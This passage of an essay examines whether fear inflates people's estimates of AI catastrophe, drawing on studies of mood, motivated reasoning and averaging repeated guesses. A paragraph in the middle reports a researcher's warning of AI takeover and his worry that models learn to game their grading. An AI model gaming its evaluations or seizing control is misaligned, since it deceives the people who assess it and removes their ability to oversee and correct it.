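The last difference is that the subject itself causes the fear. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes the closest thing to a direct test, an experiment from her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI risk or none. One article covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and a third moved from fear to hope. Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high) and judged how likely a catastrophe was within five and ten years.

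The frightening article raised judgments of existential risk most and the hopeful one least. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% chose the highest rating, compared with 2% of those who read no article. They were also a third as likely to choose the lowest rating. Johanna also asked which emotions people had felt while reading, and her analysis pointed to fear as the main reason for the rise. People found the frightening article less credible, which limited the rise.

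This is good evidence that a frightening article about AI raises estimates, but weaker evidence that fear is the cause, because the frightening article also left out the reasons for hope. People who found the dangers convincing would also have been more frightened by them, so we would expect fear and high ratings to go together whichever came first. Johanna herself calls the work highly imperfect and advises caution.

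A smaller experiment has the same problem. In *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media*, a 2026 preprint, 170 Americans read about either social networks where AI agents talk to each other without people, or uses of AI centred on people. Those who read about the AI networks saw AI as more of an existential threat and felt more anxious about it, and heavy users of AI accounted for most of the difference. Because the reading raised both anxiety and perceived threat, the result doesn't show whether one caused the other.

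Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three much larger experiments, with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits. SciTechDaily reports that the catastrophe headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but they stayed much more worried about present harms such as biased decisions and job losses. The outcome was how concerned people were, which is different from how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

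Researchers could separate the effect of fear from the effect of what people read by giving everyone the same frightening article. They would then calm a random half of the readers, as in the slow-breathing experiment, before asking everyone to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe.

### Anxious people's opinions of AI

Other researchers have looked for links between people's anxiety and their views of AI without trying to change either. Guingrich and Graziano, in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, found that lonelier and more neurotic people (those more prone to negative emotions) took a less favourable view of AI's large-scale impact. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, the participants were 402 Americans surveyed in June 2023. They rated their agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world".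 An anxious person is likely to agree with many statements that begin "I worry", so these partly measure anxiety a second time.

Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, surveyed 1,151 adults in 2024 and measured nine attitudes, including general unease about AI and fear that AI systems will dominate people. The strongest predictors of general unease were suspicion about surveillance and misuse, and a sense that society overlooks AI's risks. *From Locus of Control to Fear* describes a 2023 survey of 1,849 young adults in four Arab countries, in which people who found uncertainty harder to bear were more afraid of robots and AI. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review from 2026, suggests that a habit of expecting the worst from uncertain events may reinforce distress about extinction.

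These findings concern how afraid people are, but Ruth is asking about their probability estimates. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured both anxiety and a stated probability of extinction by AI in the same people, let alone repeated both measurements as the anxiety faded. Even a strong correlation between the two wouldn't show which caused the other.

Personal accounts can at least show what such a study would look for. *(Somewhat) More Optimistic* is by someone who was finishing a book on AI risk with a professional risk analyst, and they had worked with another analyst on a formal assessment that put the chance of extinction by 2070 at 12.8%. For about two months the writer felt that doom was inevitable. Then the feeling lifted for no specific reason, which bothered the writer, who wondered whether people are simply wired for optimism.

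A 12.8% chance of extinction is dreadful but far from certainty, so the writer's feeling that it was inevitable never matched the calculation. The writer describes no new finding about AI that would explain the change of heart, and might have given a much higher gut estimate during those two months than the figure in the book. One person's story can't show how common such a gap is.

### High estimates from people who may be calm

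Some critics treat a high estimate as a psychological symptom. *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, a forum post, argues that extreme fears of AI often stem from paranoia, obsessive worry or a need for control, and compares them with several psychiatric disorders. It offers no data on people with these fears.

Even if very anxious people were twice as likely as others to give high estimates, most high estimates could still come from people who aren't very anxious. Suppose that 10 people in every 100 are very anxious, and that 4 of those 10 give a high estimate, as do 18 of the other 90. Then only 4 of the 22 people with high estimates, or 18%, are very anxious, so guessing that someone is very anxious because they gave a high estimate would usually be wrong.

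Polls also suggest that many people think catastrophe is likely without being in acute distress. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53% said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. It's hard to believe that half the country was in acute distress about this, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. However, the pollsters didn't ask for a probability, and some people who answered "somewhat likely" might have said 5% if asked for a number.

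People can also reach high estimates from their general worldview. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) reports that a third of people in a US survey felt that the world would end in their lifetimes. Someone who expects this for religious reasons and looks forward to what comes next may give a very high estimate and still feel happy.

Several AI researchers made alarming forecasts in the autumn of 2026. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards AI models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A takeover wouldn't necessarily cause extinction, so his statement isn't directly comparable with Ruth's numbers.

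Evan Hubinger's September estimate of more than 10% within a decade was explicitly personal. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he also judged current models low-risk, so his estimate must mainly reflect danger from later ones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its forecasts that November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Every author now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

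Nobody has reported how anxious any of these people were, but Ruth can assess what they said without knowing. Other researchers can check whether AI models game their grading and whether AI is speeding up research, and the answers won't depend on how Christiano or the forecasters felt.

### Evidence that arrives between the two estimates

A frightened person may want to go back to the estimate they gave before they became afraid. Ruth can't, because she had never thought about AI before her bad week. But suppose her sister calmly put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 10% in 2024, said 60% during a frightened week in November 2026, and decided once she felt better that 10% had been right.

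If she went back to her 2024 estimate of 10%, she would be ignoring two years of evidence as well as her fear. She might have reached that estimate by multiplying a 50% chance that AI would overtake human abilities by 2050 by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it did. If forecasts like those of the AI Futures Project persuade her that the first figure should now be 90%, her estimate should be 18%, however calm she is. Fear may still have inflated the estimate she gave in November, since 18% is well below 60%.

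The same news can change her estimate far more when the deadline is earlier. If she had given AI a 10% chance of overtaking people by 2030 and now gives it 70%, her estimate for catastrophe by 2030 should rise from 2% to 14%.

By the time of the Harvard event, AI had already progressed faster than some forecasts predicted. Kestin and Soares note that it had performed well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, more than a decade before forecasters in 2021 had expected. Anyone who gave a low probability of AI catastrophe in 2021 because such abilities seemed far off no longer has that reason.

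News can also justify a lower number, for instance if researchers find a reliable way to stop models from gaming their grading. Time by itself lowers an estimate slightly when the deadline is fixed. If the chance of catastrophe between 2024 and 2050 was 20%, and the danger was the same every year, by 2026 the chance for the remaining years would be just under 19%.

Timing matters especially for frightened people because fear and evidence often arrive together. Many of those who panicked in September 2026 had just learned that some of the people building AI think it may kill everyone. That was upsetting, but it was also information that their calm estimates from August had left out. If they returned to those estimates once they felt better, they would discard what they had learned as well as what the fear had added.

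Ruth made her two estimates only a month apart, but her later estimate of 20% should still reflect anything important that happened in that month. She may have missed something if she recovered by avoiding all news about AI.

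## Telling a correction from motivated reassurance

Ruth feels much better since lowering her estimate from 80% to 20%, but she can't tell from her relief which number to believe. She would feel just as relieved whether she had corrected an estimate inflated by fear or talked herself into a lower one because she couldn't bear the higher one. To tell a correction from motivated reassurance, she has to look at how her estimate came down, and how far.

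### How people come to believe what they want

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by a person's goals. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want one particular answer. Motivated reassurance involves a directional goal.

People can't simply believe whatever they like, though. Kunda argues that they try to build a case that would convince an impartial observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. They search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and feel objective because they don't notice that they would have found different ones if they had wanted the opposite conclusion.

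In one of Kunda's studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Caffeine consumption made no such difference among men, or among women when the article described the health risks as minor. So the extra doubt came only from readers who would be in serious danger if the article was true.

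Ruth would be in serious danger if the arguments about AI were right, so she may have found faults in them that she would otherwise have missed. Her impression that she weighed them fairly is weak evidence that she did, since the women who doubted the caffeine article may well have had the same impression.

Some evidence suggests that people's wishes affect the probabilities they state less than their other judgments. Engelmann and colleagues, who found wishful thinking in people threatened with an electric shock, cite a 2007 meta-analysis. It found that people tend to predict the outcomes they want, but did not find that they give those outcomes higher probabilities. Kunda suggests that people may agree on a percentage and still interpret it differently depending on what they want, so that a 60% chance seems "slightly likely" to one person and "somewhat likely" to another. If this is true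 of Ruth, her wish for comfort may have had little effect on her 20% estimate, but it may lead her to treat a one in five chance of extinction as good news.

It is also hard to prove that a particular person is thinking wishfully. Engelmann and colleagues give the example of people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, who are often optimistic about their chances and reluctant to be tested. This looks like wishful thinking, but researchers can't be sure without comparing these people with others who have the same evidence and less reason to hope. Ruth can't make that comparison either, because she can't repeat the month without wanting to live. She can still look for three signs, all useful but fallible.

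### Whether her other fears fell too

Suppose Ruth also estimated, during her bad week, the chance that someone would burgle her flat within a year. If that estimate later fell along with her estimate for AI, a change of mood is probably the reason, since sad stories raised estimates for all kinds of danger in Johnson and Tversky's study. If only the AI estimate fell, she should suspect a cause specific to AI, such as new evidence or a wish to stop worrying about it.

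She can also compare the sizes of the two falls. Suppose her burglary estimate went from 15% to 10%, so her odds fell by a factor of about 1.6. If mood inflated her odds for AI by the same factor, removing that inflation would reduce her 80% to about 71%. She would need another explanation for the fall from 71% to 20%.

However, a change of mood may affect estimates about only one subject. Butler and Mathews expected students' anxiety about exams to raise mainly their estimates of doing badly in them, with a wider effect in students high in trait anxiety. In the exam group as a whole, the effect extended to other risks, but they also linked the students' growing anxiety specifically to a higher judged risk of failing. If fear of AI can work in this narrower way, Ruth's estimate for AI could have fallen without her other estimates falling, purely because she stopped being afraid.

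A general fall in her estimates can mislead Ruth too. During the month she might have read a good book about how news coverage makes rare dangers seem common, and lowered all her estimates because of what she learned, which would look like a change of mood. Or, if she came to believe that companies could control their AI systems, she should also lower her estimates for cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, because AI could cause both. Dangers unrelated to AI, such as burglaries and burst pipes, are better for this comparison.

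The comparison also requires estimates that Ruth wrote down at the time, since people misremember their old forecasts. People who are terrified of extinction rarely record how likely they think a burst pipe is, so she may have to wait for her next bad week to try this.

### How she calmed down

Sleep, exercise and the passing of time can calm a person whether or not AI is dangerous. If Ruth recovered in one of these ways before reconsidering her estimate, she had less need of a comforting answer. Suppose instead that she lay awake searching for reasons why AI won't kill everyone, and stopped when she found one that let her sleep. She would have stopped because she felt better, and might have missed an article that would have raised her estimate again.

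A 1978 study described by Kunda gives some support to this distinction. People who freely agree to argue for something they don't believe often come to believe it a little more, which spares them from feeling foolish, but people in the study who had taken a tranquilizer didn't. Kunda suggests that people take their agitation as a sign that something worrying may be true, and then look for reasons why it isn't. On this account, Ruth was most tempted to reassure herself while she was still frightened, and a few good nights' sleep would have reduced the temptation.

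But Kunda thinks agitation matters less when people have an obvious reason for concern, such as a diagnosis of a deadly disease. Someone convinced that AI will kill her children can want to hear otherwise without feeling agitated. She may keep looking for reassurance long after she has calmed down.

It isn't enough for Ruth to know that she got help, because some therapists teach people to relax and others argue against their estimates.

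Looking for reassurance can also lead people to a good argument. Kunda describes an experiment that used a well-known puzzle, in which a witness to a hit-and-run says the car was green. Suppose 15% of the cars in town are green and the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 such accidents, green cars would cause 15, and the witness would correctly call 12 of them green. Other cars would cause 85, and the witness would wrongly call 17 of those green. So when the witness says "green", the chance that the car was green is 12 in 29, or about 41%.

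Most people ignore how common green cars are, which here leads them to say 80%. In the experiment, people asked to answer as the lawyer for the green car company did use this information, and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare. Their role gave them a reason to want a low number, and they found a sound argument for it that most people overlook. Kunda points out that they may just have thought harder about the puzzle. Either way, Ruth can't dismiss a reply to the arguments for catastrophe just because she was desperate for one when she found it.

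A person can also calm down without looking for reassurance and still end up with a poor estimate. Suppose a man takes up running after a bad week and doesn't think about AI for three months. When a colleague asks for his doom estimate, he says 5%, but only because he feels well and has forgotten most of the arguments that worried him.

### Naming the step that changed

Ruth's friend could ask her which part of the argument she now sees differently. Suppose Ruth says that in her bad week she gave a 90% chance that nobody would notice a dangerous AI system in time, but lowered it to 45% after reading how researchers test these systems. Someone else can check that reason, which they couldn't do if she could say only that she felt more hopeful.

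She should also check whether the step explains the whole fall in her estimate. If her 80% came from multiplying the chances of several steps, halving one of those chances reduces it to 40%. To reach 20%, she would have to find another change that halves the estimate again.

People who reason towards a conclusion they want are often good at naming steps. Kunda and a colleague gave people a detailed description of a study that found, depending on the version, that caffeine worsened or slowed a serious disease. Participants with a reason to dislike the finding listed fewer strengths in the study and rated its methods as less sound. They still rated its stronger features above its weaker ones, but judged all of them more harshly. Ruth might likewise point to a real weakness in the case for catastrophe that she noticed only because she was looking for one.

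Someone who lowers her estimate can test her reason by asking whether she would have accepted the same kind of argument for a higher one. Kunda describes research on people who judged studies more harshly when the conclusions went against their views. Telling them to be objective made no difference. The bias disappeared when they considered how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite.

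Suppose Ruth lowered her estimate because forecasters are often wrong about AI. In 2021, forecasters underestimated how well AI would do at the Mathematical Olympiad. If that mistake wouldn't make her raise her estimate, she shouldn't lower it just because forecasters might be overestimating AI now.

In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgments were less biased, but only if they knew before they saw the evidence. Asking Ruth to defend her 20% at the end of the month won't improve the thinking she has already done. To guard against this bias, she could have written down which claims would change her mind, and roughly how much, before she opened the replies.

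A person may also correct an estimate without being able to name a faulty step in the argument. Suppose Ruth's reasons in her bad week supported only 50%, but dread raised her estimate to 80%. She would be right to return to 50% when the dread lifted, even though her argument contained no mistake. She should still be able to give reasons for her new estimate. If it fell to 20% and she can defend only 50%, part of the fall may have been a correction and the rest reassurance.

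### How much of the fall mood can explain

Fear would need to have a very large effect to explain the whole sixteenfold fall in Ruth's odds. In the classic experiments with sad and happy stories, mood changed people's estimates of the number of deaths by a factor of 2.44 at most. If Ruth would have said 20% in an ordinary mood, multiplying her odds by 2.44 would raise her estimate to only 38%, and multiplying them by 1.74 would raise it to 30%.

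Working backwards leads to the same conclusion. Converting her 80% estimate to odds and dividing by 2.44 lowers it to 62%. Something else, such as what she read or her wish for comfort, must explain the rest of the fall to 20%.

Mood can more easily explain a smaller change. Someone who goes from 30% to 20%, for example, has lowered her odds by a factor of only about 1.7.

This calculation is only an illustration. Johnson and Tversky's participants estimated how many people die, and nobody has shown that a mood that multiplies those estimates also multiplies the odds of a single event. If the starting estimate is 20%, multiplying the odds by 2.44 gives 38%, while multiplying the probability gives 49%. But multiplying the probability can't work for every estimate, because it would turn 50% into 122%.

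Fear could also have affected Ruth's estimate more than once. If she weighed five separate arguments and fear multiplied her odds by an extra 1.74 each time, fear alone would have multiplied them by about 16, enough to take her from 20% to 80%. The calculation therefore counts against a single effect of the size found in laboratories, but it doesn't rule out several effects that compounded.

The 20% is also hard to explain as motivated reassurance. Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as a gap in accuracy of about 8 percentage points, which wouldn't account for a fall of 60 points, though Ruth had a whole month to reassure herself.

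### Averaging the two numbers

If Ruth can't tell which estimate is better, she could average them. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, then unexpectedly asked them again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart.

Averaging helps most when one guess is too high and the other too low. Suppose an event happened in 1700, and you guess 1710 and later 1680. Your guesses are 10 and 20 years out, but their average, 1695, is only 5 years out. If your second guess is 1720 instead, the average is 1715, which is worse than your first guess.

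Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested a way to make the second guess more useful. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, and the first guesses were typically off by about 130 years. Half the students then guessed again, and averaging their two guesses reduced the error by only 0.3%. The others assumed that their first guess was wrong, thought of reasons why, and decided whether those reasons made it too high or too low before guessing again. Averaging reduced their error by 4.1%, though about a quarter of them became less accurate. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's reduced the error by 7.1%.

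Ruth could do this exercise with her 20% by assuming it was wrong, looking for reasons why, and making another estimate. This might also help against motivated reassurance, because she would have to look for reasons she would rather not find.

The largest test used a competition at Dutch casinos, where visitors could win €100,000 by guessing how many objects were in a large container shaped like a champagne glass. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed about 1.2 million guesses from three years of the competition. When a person's two guesses were made at the same time, their average had a squared error 16–18% lower than that of a typical single guess. When the guesses were more than five weeks apart, it was about 30% lower.

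People chose when to guess again, so something other than the delay may explain part of this difference. According to van Dolder and van den Assem, Steegen's (2014) replication of Vul and Pashler's experiment didn't find that waiting helped.

These competitions also show that averaging your own guesses reduces only the random part of your error, which changes from one guess to the next. It doesn't reduce your own bias, such as a habit of misjudging the size of containers, or any bias that everyone shares.

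In the casino data, personal bias contributed about twice as much to the squared error as random variation did. Suppose that, leaving out the bias everyone shares, a single guess has a squared error of 3, with 1 from random variation and 2 from personal bias. Averaging two of your own guesses halves the random part and leaves 2.5. Even averaging a thousand of your own guesses would leave about 2. Averaging one of your guesses with a stranger's halves both parts and leaves 1.5. Averaging your own guesses works better when there are long gaps between them, but van Dolder and van den Assem still conclude that averaging a large number of guesses from one person is barely better than averaging two from different people.

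Fear in a bad week differs from both kinds of error because it affects only one of the two estimates and always pushes it in the same direction. Suppose Owen, who has been repeating the 60% from his own bad week, makes a fresh estimate of 20%. His odds were 1.5 and are now 0.25. To average the two estimates in log-odds, he multiplies the odds and takes the square root, which gives 0.61, or 38%. The ordinary average is 40%. The two methods differ more for extreme numbers. For 1% and 50%, the ordinary average is about 26% and the log-odds average is 9%.

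If Owen's 20% is unbiased and fear accounts for the whole gap between it and his 60%, fear multiplied his odds by 6. Averaging the two estimates to 38% halves the bias in log-odds but leaves his odds at about 2.4 times what they should be, so he would have done better to discard the frightened estimate. If his 60% was sound and the 20% was motivated reassurance, the average again keeps half the error. The errors cancel only if fear raised one estimate and reassurance lowered the other by a similar amount.

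He could reduce the effect of fear further by averaging more estimates. If he made a new one every week for a year and was frightened in five of those weeks, the average would contain only about a tenth of the bias that fear adds to a single estimate. But if he read only one side of the argument all year, averaging would not reduce the bias from his reading.

For Ruth, averaging 80% and 20% gives 50% by either method. That compromise is reasonable if she knows nothing about where the numbers came from, but she usually knows something. A doctor who gives a 60% chance of cancer before a scan and 20% after it shouldn't average the two and tell the patient 38%, because the second estimate is already based on everything behind the first. If Ruth spent the month reading good replies while keeping the original arguments in mind, averaging would discard half of what she learned.

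The casino guesses also had a correct answer that stayed the same for weeks. Nobody seems to have tested whether averaging improves estimates made once in terror and once in calm. If the results carry over, Ruth would gain more from another person's estimate than from another of her own. She should ask someone who has read different things and hasn't heard her numbers, and choose that person before she knows what they think. If she asks only the friend who told her it was all anxiety, she may just be looking for reassurance again.
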